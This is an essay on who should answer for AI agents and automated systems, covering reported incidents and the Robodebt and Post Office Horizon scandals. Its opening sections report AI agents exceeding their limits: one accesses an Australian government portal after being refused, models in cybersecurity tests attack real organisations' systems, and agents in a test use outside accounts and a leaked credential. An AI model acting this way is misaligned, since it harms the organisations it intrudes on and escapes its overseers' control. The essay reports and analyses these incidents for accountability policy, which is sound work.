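OpenAI knew about the incident for at least four weeks before it notified anyone in the Australian government, and twelve weeks passed between the access and the email. At the hearing, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said it had wanted to understand the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had treated the incident as a technical matter for technical contacts. OpenAI now monitors training runs as they happen, and Kwon said this had allowed it to report a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours.

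OpenAI could trace the access to its own agent and the task it had set, but Services Australia apparently could not have. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An identifier would have helped, because the agent at first used the portal in the ordinary way and could have presented one then. But the portal would have had to require one, and someone would still have had to notice that the agent was misbehaving.

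The emails and text messages that the government released in November show its own response almost minute by minute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to build a timeline, but for OpenAI it gives only a date by which the company had recorded the incident. A forum would also want to know who at OpenAI decided that an agent without the usual safeguards could do research on the open web, and what that person expected it to do when a website refused its requests.

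### Developer and evaluator

Responsibility was harder to divide in the tests run by Irregular, a contractor that measures how well AI models can attack computer systems. The developers supplied the models, and Irregular supplied simulated networks for them to attack. The developers had told the models they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet, and a few models attacked real organisations' systems.

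Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with the contractor Irregular and said that neither company had known about the internet connection. OpenAI (2026) described it as a misconfiguration of the testing environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* agreed that the access was unintentional but argued that realistic tests sometimes need the internet. It also admitted that Irregular had, through "human oversight", given a fictional target company a name that matched a real website.

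Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good approach to repairs because a company that takes it will check the whole arrangement, not just its own part. It is less useful to an organisation whose database a model entered, because that organisation may want to know who was supposed to check the connection. A developer that runs a model without its normal safeguards is relying on the test environment to contain it, so the developer should demand evidence that it will. The evaluator should be responsible for the accuracy of that evidence.

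Irregular now plans to agree with its customers on a written account of each test's setup and assumptions. Someone will have to check an assumption such as "no internet access" if the account must list it with the name of the person who checked and the date.

The published accounts still don't quite match. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents in three scenarios. Irregular may be counting the underlying fault while Anthropic counts its consequences, but an outsider can't tell without the records.

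The companies also decided separately when to tell the public. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July and published its findings three days later. Google, whose Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, heard from Irregular in late July but did not confirm the incidents publicly until September. It had thought public disclosure unnecessary but made sure the three companies knew, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Constantin (2026) observed in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that people had taken the breaches for separate failures at four developers, when they came largely from one problem at one supplier.

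In July the UK's AI Security Institute had trouble with a test in which it had connected agents to the internet so that they could download tools. The institute wanted them to attack only a simulated network, and it named several systems as off limits. The people who ran the test knew the limits they intended, but their instructions didn't say how the agents could use the internet. Some agents used outside accounts and services in ways that the institute considered unsanctioned. OpenAI reports that the institute identified the omission as a possible cause.

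### What the authoriser owes

An action is authorised if it falls within the approved purpose and limits, even if it turns out badly. The order for 40 sensors was authorised. If the frozen sensors cause a blackout, the head of purchasing must explain to the households why she let agents buy safety equipment without an engineer checking the specification. She can't reply that the agent chose the sensors, because her approval covered its choices.

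An order for 400 sensors would have been outside the authorisation. The head of purchasing would not have approved it, so nobody could fairly ask her to justify it. She would have to explain the limit, including how the agency enforced it and whether anyone had tested it. If the limit was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, she should have expected the agent to exceed it sometimes. The agency would also have to stop further orders, tell the supplier quickly and perhaps pay. An organisation can't easily avoid responsibility for what its software does. Air Canada lost a case in which it denied liability for what its online chatbot had told a customer.

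An agent may do something that nobody considered. Suppose the agent could not find 40 sensors for sale, so it broke into a supplier's stock system and reserved some. The head of purchasing had set limits on suppliers and spending, but had not thought to forbid breaking into computer systems. She owes evidence of what she did beforehand to find out how such agents behave, so that a forum can judge whether she should have foreseen the break-in. She needs to tell the supplier at once, even if she doesn't yet understand what happened. She should also suspend the approval until someone has decided whether to allow actions of this kind.

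After the first incidents of the summer, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, remarked in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that no one had specifically authorised the agents' actions. That leaves open whether anyone had forbidden them. In the Irregular tests, the developers had meant to confine the attacks to a simulation, so the attacks on real systems went beyond what they had approved. Irregular usually checks whether a fictional company shares its name with a real one, but its first check missed the website.

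Depending on the limits OpenAI had set, the Medicare access may have gone beyond what the company had authorised, or nobody there may have considered it. OpenAI would struggle to call it unforeseeable, though, because it was having outside testers measure how well its models could break into computers.

An authoriser can rely less on foresight by forbidding everything the authorisation doesn't list. If the purchasing agent may contact only five suppliers' ordering pages, it may not use the stock system, even if nobody thought to forbid that. This works less well for a research agent, which is useful partly because it can visit websites that nobody listed.

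### What the records leave out

Someone who controls a log can alter it. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) proposes a ledger that links its entries with codes, each calculated partly from the entry before, so that changing an old entry creates a mismatch with the later codes. The codes protect an entry only after the system has written it, and they can't reveal an action that the system never recorded. Someone who controls the whole ledger could also hide a change by recalculating all the codes, unless an outsider has kept a copy of a recent one.

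A complete log may be too large to search. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. A fourth had happened in January, but the company did not discover it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In that scan of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial search had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewer was the company's own model. Irregular says that logs of hacking tests are full of suspicious activity by design, and that its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on its own search, which an electricity agency could not afford.

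Suppliers hold much of the evidence. The agency would have the order for the sensors, but the company that runs the agent might have the only record of the steps that led to the order. Irregular wants developers and testers to agree, before an incident occurs, on how they will share transcripts. The agency should put a similar agreement in its contract, because after a blackout the supplier may face a lawsuit and have reasons to say little.

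Detailed records also put privacy at risk. Under the scheme that South and colleagues propose, the company that verifies people's logins could track which services their agents use. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activity may identify its user even if the record omits her name. The agency could reduce the risk by giving suppliers a code for the engineer and revealing her name only to someone with a legal right to it.

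If six engineers share one account, its signature doesn't show which of them signed. Agents can create a similar problem. OpenAI reports that during the AI Security Institute's test, one of its models used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public, so the outside service's records might have pointed to the wrong company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also warns about stolen identifiers. Investigators should therefore use an identifier as a starting point and never as the only evidence against someone.

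Logs also tend not to record decisions that people make by doing nothing. Seck distinguishes systems that a person can override from systems that can't act until a person approves. If the engineer could only have cancelled the order, the log would look the same whether she had considered it carefully or been away from her desk. If the order needed her approval, the log would at least show that she gave it, though she may have become so used to approving requests that she no longer reads them.

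Seck also notes that ordinary logs show what a system did but not why, and he would have the AI record its reasoning at each step. This might help explain why the agent picked those sensors, although a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. It would not explain why the head of purchasing let agents buy safety equipment at all. She would have to write down her reasons when she signed the standing authorisation, and every order should link to them.

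## Why responsibility should last until the outcome is known

Even if every sensor order links back to the reasons the head of purchasing gave, she may have left the agency by the time a sensor freezes. If her duty to answer ended with her job, investigators could read her reasons but not question her about them. The fifth premise of the argument for named authorisation is that this duty should last until the outcome is known. A lasting duty matters most when harm takes years to surface, as it did with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients, and with the accounting software at Britain's Post Office.

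Responsibility that lasts until the outcome is known might make authorisers more careful, give the people they harm an explanation, and help later authorisers judge risks. Not all of these benefits depend on keeping the same person responsible.

### What a distant penalty is worth

A selfish authoriser would compare what he gains by approving a system with what he expects to lose if it does harm:

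expected cost = chance of harm × chance of attribution × chance that investigators can still reach him × penalty

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the old director of the electricity agency thinks there is a 2% chance that the switching system will do serious harm, and a 50% chance that investigators would trace the approval to him if it did. The penalty is £10 million. If the harm came immediately, they could certainly make him pay, so his expected cost is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 × £10 million, or £100,000. He would therefore turn down a £50,000 bonus for approving the system.

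Now suppose the harm takes *n* years to appear, and that 15% of office-holders leave each year and become unreachable. The chance that investigators can still reach him is 0.85 to the power *n*. After ten years it is just under 20%, so his expected cost is about £19,700. Taking the bonus then leaves him about £30,000 better off on average, although the households face the same danger.

| Years until the harm appears | Chance of reaching him | Expected cost, 50% attribution | Expected cost, certain attribution |
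|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| 4 | 52% | £52,200 | £104,400 |
| 6 | 38% | £37,700 | £75,400 |
| 10 | 20% | £19,700 | £39,400 |

Better records would help, but at ten years the expected cost would still be below the bonus even if attribution were certain. Being able to reach people who have left would help more. If investigators could still reach 80% of former office-holders, for example because the agency had held back part of their pay, the expected cost at ten years would be about £84,000 with attribution still at 50%.

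To make up for a ten-year delay and restore the original expected cost of £100,000, the penalty would have to be about £51 million, and few directors could pay even £10 million. At the same odds, the £81,620 fine on TSB's former chief information officer would have an expected cost of only £816, even with no delay. Most of what an individual stands to lose is therefore his career and reputation, and a director close to retirement has less of a career left. The agency could pay £10 million and will not retire, but it has to give its director some reason to care about its money.

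The calculation also treats a pound lost in ten years as equal to a pound lost today. Someone who discounts future costs by 10% a year would value a certain loss of £100,000 in ten years at about £38,600. He would take the bonus even if he knew that investigators could always reach him.

Real directors probably don't do such sums, and the studies of auditors and family doctors only modestly supported the idea that naming people makes them careful. But the calculation supports the claim that if fear of questions makes an authoriser careful at all, it will do so less when he expects to have left before anyone asks them.

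### What the families are owed

The families deserve an explanation whether or not the prospect of giving one made the director careful. When he signed, he accepted a risk on their behalf for as long as the system ran under his approval, and that risk included a failure in the sixth year as much as one in the first week. If his duty to answer lapsed after two years, only people harmed before then would get an explanation, even though he had made the same decision about everyone.

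If the file is good enough, his successor could tell the families most of what they want to know, so this argument depends less than the incentive argument on being able to reach him. The families would still need him to explain whatever the file leaves out, such as why he thought a year of testing was enough.

The duty should still end at some point. Memories fade, and nobody should have to defend at ninety an approval they signed at forty for a system scrapped decades ago. A sensible limit is the period in which the approved use could still cause harm, plus a reasonable time for the harm to come to light. If a successor properly reauthorises the system in the meantime, the successor should answer for the decision to keep it running. The original approver should then answer only for their own decision and for what they told the successor.

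### Learning from results

An authoriser can't tell how good her estimates of risk are until she sees what happens. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, use packs of cards to explain when people learn from results. People learn about the proportion of red cards when they draw from a pack of unknown composition, but not when they draw from an ordinary pack and put each card back, because they already know the proportion.

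A new AI system is more like the unknown pack. Suppose an authoriser approved 40 systems and recorded a 2% chance of serious failure for each. She should expect about one failure. If five systems fail, she and her successors should stop trusting her estimates, because if those estimates were right and the failures were independent, the chance of five or more was only about 0.1%. Nobody could make this check if the estimates were lost when the people who made them left.

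The threat of punishment can hinder learning, though, because an engineer who expects a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss. Air accident investigators deal with this by focusing on preventing accidents and leaving blame to the courts. For AI, it may make sense for people to have a duty to explain their decisions even after they can no longer be penalised for them. A director who no longer faces penalties has little incentive to be careful, but he may be more willing to tell the truth.

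### Equally careful, unequally lucky

Suppose two neighbouring agencies buy the same switching system. Their directors read the same test reports, ask the same questions and sign the same conditions. One region has mild winters, and its director retires without an accident. In the other, a sensor fails in an ice storm and people die. The longer the directors remain responsible, the more time there is for bad luck to affect one and not the other. If responsibility lasts until the outcome is known, the unlucky director will spend his retirement answering questions that nobody asks his colleague.

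Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed this problem, which philosophers call moral luck, in a pair of 1976 papers. Nagel began with the principle that it is wrong to judge people for what they can't control. Yet almost everyone judges a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement more harshly if a pedestrian happens to be there. Nagel thought that applying the principle consistently would leave hardly anything to judge, since nobody fully controls their temperament or the situations they meet. He doubted the problem had a solution.

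Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander and may want to make amends. Other people will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would think it odd if he agreed at once and felt no worse than someone who had only seen the accident. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. The example suggests that a person can owe some response to a harm because he caused it, whether or not he deserves blame.

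The unlucky director has more reason than the lorry driver to respond, because he deliberately accepted a risk to other people. Facing the families is a burden his colleague was lucky to avoid. It would be unjust for the families or the public to also blame him more than they would blame his colleague, since the two were equally careful.

Careless directors can be lucky too. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well, so nobody may ever find out that a director signed without reading anything. An agency could make things fairer by examining a random sample of old approvals, including those for systems that have worked. Careless directors would then be more likely to be identified, and could no longer count on luck to protect them.

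### Judging decisions by their results

Forums may struggle to keep blame separate from results. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated the thinking behind a series of medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that killed 8% of the people who had it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew everything relevant that the doctor had known. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

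In another experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing between packs of cards for both of them. Each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. In one version, the classmate drew first from a pack with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary pack. Switching made more sense after a loss than after a win, because a black card suggested that the first pack had fewer red cards. The students still preferred the winner. Of the 29 whose classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let that person choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 whose classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

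Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the medical experiment with 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected how people rated decisions.

A real inquiry has months to work and can call experts, which may reduce the bias. But it also has to work out how likely a disaster looked at the time, whereas Baron and Hershey told the students the odds. In an earlier study by Baruch Fischhoff, people who knew how a story had ended overestimated how likely that ending had seemed to people who did not know. Investigators of the blackout might likewise overestimate how clearly the director could have seen the danger, and might also condemn a reasonable decision because people died.

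Results are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. If investigators don't know what the director had read, a disaster gives them some reason to suspect that he ignored a warning. They no longer have that reason once they have seen everything he saw.

### Accountability for process and for outcome

One response to outcome bias is to hold people accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) instead of how it turned out (outcome accountability). *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces errors of judgement, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. Accountability encouraged careful thought only when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it. They also had to expect questions from a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know and who cared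 more about their reasoning than about a particular result.

An authoriser does not meet those conditions if her board has already told her which answer it wants. *Do the Right Thing* found a related problem among advertising professionals in a simulated meeting. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable.

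Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe experimental research that favours process accountability, but also point out blind spots in it. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. In relatively simple tasks, people accountable for process consistently judged better than people accountable for outcomes. That advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, where the clues mattered in combination. The blackout came from a similar combination, of a failed sensor and ice. The failed sensor might have done no harm in mild weather, and the agency might have managed the ice with a working sensor.

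Process accountability can also reward paperwork. Outcome accountability gives a director a reason to worry about ice storms, but punishes him for bad luck. A reasonable compromise is for the forum to base its questions on the outcome, but blame someone only if the decision was bad. After the blackout, the forum would ask about sensors failing in heavy ice, which an auditor reading the paperwork might never have thought of. It would then judge whether the director should have thought of it.

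### Duff's distinction

The philosopher Antony Duff gives a reason to separate asking someone to explain what happened from judging them. His *Answering for Crime* (2007) distinguishes responsibility, which he understands as having to answer to people with the standing to ask, from liability. Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) illustrates the distinction with a man who has driven into another person's parked car. The owner shouldn't blame him immediately, but can expect an explanation and criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. The driver is not to blame if he swerved to avoid a child, but he is if he swerved to avoid a snail. If his steering failed, it depends on whether he had looked after his car.

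The driver has to answer for the damage in all these cases because he did it. Duff thinks that doing the damage creates a presumption that he is to blame, which a good answer can defeat. Duff calls answerability "strict" when it applies before anyone has shown fault, and he thinks it is usually strict in ordinary moral life.

In criminal courts, prosecutors must normally prove intention, recklessness or some other fault before the accused has anything to answer. But Duff gives examples of offences that follow the moral pattern instead. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper who sold unsafe food can avoid conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions.

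Under strict answerability for AI, the families would have to show only that the harm came from a use the director had authorised. He would then have to explain why he accepted the risk, and he would deserve blame only if his explanation was inadequate. This deals with the worst part of the moral luck objection, because a careful director would not be condemned for bad luck. He would still have to explain his decision, but he agreed to do so when he signed the authorisation.

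An inquiry can fairly expect the director to show that he took care, because he had the best opportunity to keep the evidence. A court that might fine or imprison him should require proof that he was careless, as the British Senior Managers Regime does.

Lasting responsibility requires a record of what the director knew when he signed. Suppose he says six years later that the engineers had assured him the sensors were reliable in ice. He may be lying, or he may sincerely remember a conversation that took place after he signed. A dated authorisation, filed with its evidence and reasons, would let the forum check. It would also protect him if he had been careful, because investigators would not have to infer what he knew from how badly things went.

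Baron and Hershey's students were biased even though they had all the relevant information, so a complete file won't prevent bias by itself. The forum could mix the file with others for systems that had worked, and give them all to outside experts without telling them what happened. If the experts approved the decision, it would be hard to call the director careless. This wouldn't work after a famous disaster, because any competent expert would recognise the case.

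### Refusing to stay out of trouble

An authoriser who expects to answer for every harm can protect herself by approving nothing. On the earlier figures, a director who had to pay £10 million whenever immediate harm followed would refuse a £50,000 bonus, even if the system would save the region £20 million, because the savings would go to other people. Penalising him only for carelessness removes this distortion in principle, since a careful director would expect to pay nothing.

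In practice, forums make mistakes. Suppose a forum wrongly penalises a careful director for 20% of the harms traced to him. His expected cost is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 × £10 million, or £20,000, so he would still approve the system. He would refuse if the error rate were above 50%. Better records might reduce these mistakes, but they also make harms easier to trace to him. If every harm were traced to him, he would refuse at any error rate above 25%. An organisation that improves its tracing without improving how it judges decisions could therefore make its careful authorisers more timid.

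Refusals attract less criticism partly because usually nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. When people can see it, they do judge cautious choices by their results. In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300, and would learn the gamble's result either way. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

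A forum could sometimes see the effects of refusal with AI as well. If one agency refuses the switching system and its neighbour adopts it, a forum can compare their blackouts over the next ten years, allowing for differences in weather and equipment. An official whose refusal looked bad in hindsight would then have to explain it, and would need the same protection from outcome bias as an official who authorised the system.

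### When strict liability is still justified

Strict liability makes someone pay or face punishment even if she took all reasonable care. Duff discusses two objections to it in criminal law, that people should have a fair opportunity to avoid punishment and that a conviction condemns someone who may have done nothing to deserve it. The practical argument for it is that proving fault is slow and expensive, so people who expect prosecutors to fail will take fewer precautions. Defenders of strict liability usually limit this argument to offences with fairly light penalties, and Duff expects many people to reject it even then.

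These objections are much weaker against making the agency compensate the families. It can do so without anyone being blamed, and it chose to run the system and could insure against its failure. If it had to pay only when someone had been careless, a careful agency could expose thousands of households to a small risk of death and owe nothing to the families of those killed. Under strict liability, it would have to pay whether or not anyone was at fault, so it would have to count their losses when deciding whether the system was worth having. The case for strict liability is strongest where the harm is irreversible, the victims had no choice, and the evidence of fault is inside software that outsiders can't examine.

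Strict personal penalties for harm are much harder to defend, because the director could lose his savings because of a storm. A modest fixed penalty for failing to keep the required record is easier to defend. He can easily avoid it, and a court would not have to decide what he was thinking six years earlier. Without a rule like this, a careless director would be better off writing nothing down, since a forum that can't establish what he knew will struggle to show he was at fault.

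## Robodebt and the Post Office: harm that surfaced years after approval

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon software both harmed people for years before anyone in charge had to explain why. Robodebt matched two sets of government records and did some division, and Horizon was an accounting system for post office branches, so neither was AI in the present sense. But long public investigations have reconstructed much of what happened, so in each case we can ask who authorised the system, what others had told them, who held the relevant posts when courts or ministers recognised the harm, and who has since paid or faced a penalty.

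### Income averaging

Australia calculates many welfare payments each fortnight from what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Tax records gave only a yearly total. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in Robodebt, explains that the system divided this total by 26 and compared the result with what the recipient had reported for each fortnight.

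Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging implied | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Apparent unreported income | None, as she claimed nothing | $1,000 |

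Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, she would seem to have received $450 too much each fortnight, or $5,850 in all, though she owes nothing.

The department then asked her to prove that she had reported her income correctly, and demanded repayment if she could not. The scheme covered income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so she might have needed payslips from an employer that had since closed.

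Officials had used averaging for decades, but only as a last resort, after experienced staff had asked recipients and their employers for details. This was slow, and in 2014 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, could check about 30,000 discrepancies a year, while a single year's tax records had produced about 260,000. Robodebt continued to use averaging but removed most of the checks that had come before it.

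### What officials told the cabinet

Staff at Human Services devised the scheme in 2014. In July, one of the department's lawyers worried about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving a figure. The director developing the idea replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". In November, the department tried income averaging on records from 2010–11, and 94% of the cases produced a debt, but the calculation could not show whether those debts were real.

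A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy. In 2014 it obtained legal advice that using averages in this way might not be consistent with the legislation.

On 20 February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, authorised the two departments to develop the proposal. According to the Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt, the memo he signed recognised that averaging would require a change in the law. A week later Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, told two officials at Social Services that the revised scheme would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had deliberately deceived them, and that he had supported the deception by deleting the reference to averaging from the proposal for the cabinet. He also added a statement that the scheme would not change how the government assessed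 income.

The cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. It was one of 51 proposals in Morrison's portfolio, and its text did not mention the averaging or the legal problem. By then the two Social Services officials had realised that the scheme still used averaging, but had come to accept Human Services' view that no new law was necessary.

Robodebt was therefore authorised on a specific date by a responsible minister and a committee that could have refused. But the document they approved left out the method that made the scheme unlawful.

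### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The scheme began as a pilot later in 2015. By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that the debts were inaccurate and perhaps illegal. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017. Less than two years after the approval, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who has the authority to investigate complaints about the federal government, asked both departments about it.

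Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, was responsible for much of the reply. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to. She left the 2014 legal advice out of the first response. In the second, she said that the advice had concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since changed its plans for averaging. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the scheme resumed.

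Robodebt continued until the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the legislation. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone. It later cancelled the debts that depended on them and refunded the money.

The two officials who misled others had gone by then. Withnell had left Human Services in 2017 and Wilson had retired in 2018. But several of the most senior people were still in government and easy to find. Morrison was prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services when the scheme began, was running Social Services.

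### The sealed referrals

The Royal Commission reported on 7 July 2023, more than eight years after the cabinet committee's decision. It found that the scheme had been flawed from the start, had not calculated income as the law required, and had often produced inaccurate results. A sealed chapter referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, and the Royal Commission barred publication of their names.

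In June 2024 the anti-corruption body announced it would not investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes its reasons, which included the burden of repeated investigations on individuals and the risk of inconsistent outcomes. After complaints, an inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest with one of the six. An independent reviewer reconsidered the decision, and a deputy commissioner began an investigation in April 2025.

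The National Anti-Corruption Commission published the results on 11 March 2026. The table separates what the Royal Commission referred from what the later investigation found.

| Person and role at the time | Concern that the Royal Commission referred | Finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Did nothing to correct a misleading cabinet proposal | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services officials |
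| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, group manager, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Withheld legal advice, then overstated the scheme's legality | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Was involved in misleading the cabinet committee and concealed the scheme's unlawfulness | No corrupt conduct |
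| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Knew that the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

Even Withnell and Wilson will not face prosecution as a result of the investigation. Both gave evidence that a criminal court could not use against them. Withnell told investigators that he wrote the misleading amendments himself and had always known about the averaging. Without those admissions, the National Anti-Corruption Commission thought there would be reasonable doubt about his role and his state of mind. Investigators who can compel answers may learn more than a court would, but if those answers are inadmissible, there may not be enough other evidence to convict.

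Felicity de Somerville called the decision "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The government had taken $11,500 from her bank account in 2017.

Public servants also faced disciplinary inquiries, which by June 2024 had found breaches by four serving and three former officials (The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*). The final count, in September, was 12 officials, including two former heads of Human Services. Agencies could reprimand, fine or demote officials who still worked for them, but not those who had left.

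Taxpayers met most of the cost. Besides refunding about A$750 million, the Australian government agreed to pay compensation to settle lawsuits, A$112 million in 2020 and a further A$475 million in September 2025.

### Should the minister have asked?

The two commissions disagreed most sharply about Morrison. The Royal Commission concluded that he had understood the role of averaging, received a warning that it was unlawful, and done nothing to make sure the departments dealt with the problem. The memo he signed in February mentioned a need for new legislation, but the proposal he took to the cabinet committee in March left this out.

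The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted former minister Morrison's evidence that he had seen no relevant inconsistency. Departments often disagreed about a proposal at first and resolved their differences later, and ministers took the final version as the department heads' assurance that they had done so. The committee met for four to six hours at a time during the weeks before the budget. If Morrison had asked what had changed, officials would probably have told him that Social Services now understood better how the scheme complied with the law. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison welcomed the Commission's conclusion as a rejection of key findings against him.

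These are good reasons to think that Morrison was not dishonest, which is the question the investigators had to answer. They are a weaker guide to how to authorise something, because they would excuse almost any minister who signed what his department gave him. The point about the likely answer is the most useful, because it implies that asking more questions would have made a minister no safer unless he had asked someone outside the two departments.

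### From a shortfall to a prosecution

Subpostmasters are mostly self-employed people who run local post offices, often inside a shop. From 1999 the Post Office, which the British government owns, required them to keep their accounts on Horizon. At the end of each accounting period, the cash in the branch was supposed to match Horizon's figure.

Suppose the software recorded a customer's £2,000 deposit twice. It would show £2,000 more than the branch held, and the subpostmaster couldn't see the central records that might reveal the duplicate. Her contract made her liable for losses caused by her carelessness or error, but the Post Office treated such a shortfall as evidence that she had been careless or had stolen the money.

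Many subpostmasters paid the shortfalls themselves. Others could not, and some of them falsely confirmed that their accounts balanced so that they could open the next morning. This exposed them to a charge of false accounting, which is easier to prove than theft. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, said that one shortfall doubled while she followed the helpline's instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

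In England and Wales, the law allows private prosecutions, so the Post Office brought most of these cases itself, as alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor. Other bodies also prosecuted, including the Department for Work and Pensions, which brought about 100 cases with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

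Courts convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to the public inquiry's figures in The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Some 236 went to prison (City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*). The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, thought there was "a real possibility" that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides.

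### Who knew that Horizon had faults

The Post Office's system began as a joint project with the government's benefits agency, built by ICL, a British company controlled by Fujitsu. In December 1998, before the launch, an adviser warned the prime minister, Tony Blair, that the system might be flawed. The benefits agency pulled out the following year, but ministers and the Post Office went ahead.

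In the first volume of his report, published in July 2025, Williams found that several senior people at the Post Office had known that the original Horizon, in use until 2010, was capable of error. Some employees also knew that the version that replaced it had bugs. City AM reports his finding that people at Fujitsu knew of the faults too, and that the Post Office "maintained a fiction" that the data was accurate. NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* points out that witnesses had said such things before, but the inquiry's chair had not. Williams has no power to rule on whether anyone committed a crime, and this volume dealt mainly with the victims and their compensation, leaving blame to a later volume.

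In July 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but it was 2020 before it gave the advice to lawyers for people already convicted.

More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office and settled in December 2019 for £58 million, most of which went on legal costs. A few days later, the High Court ruled that Horizon's faults could create false shortfalls. Paula Vennells, chief executive since 2012, had left that April, and her successor had been in the job for three months.

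### Compensation and the police

The three schemes for Horizon's victims had paid out about £1.44 billion by 31 January 2026, according to a parliamentary committee's report cited in The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). The report also found that 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Claims that needed a full assessment took 450 days on average. The government had quashed 611 convictions under a 2024 act that removed the need for individual appeals.

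Fujitsu has admitted a "moral obligation" to contribute to the compensation, but it had paid nothing by the time of the committee's report. The state owns the Post Office, so taxpayers have again paid most of the bill.

Individuals have faced few consequences so far. Vennells lost an honour in 2024. In May 2026 police had 53 people of interest and had interviewed 13 of them under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. Police aim to send files to prosecutors in early 2028, but say this could slip by up to five years unless they get almost twice as many investigators. Some of the 53 may never be charged.

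| | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | Morrison approved its development in February 2015, and a cabinet committee approved the scheme in March | Ministers and the Post Office went ahead with the system in 1999, and Post Office staff later approved prosecutions case by case |
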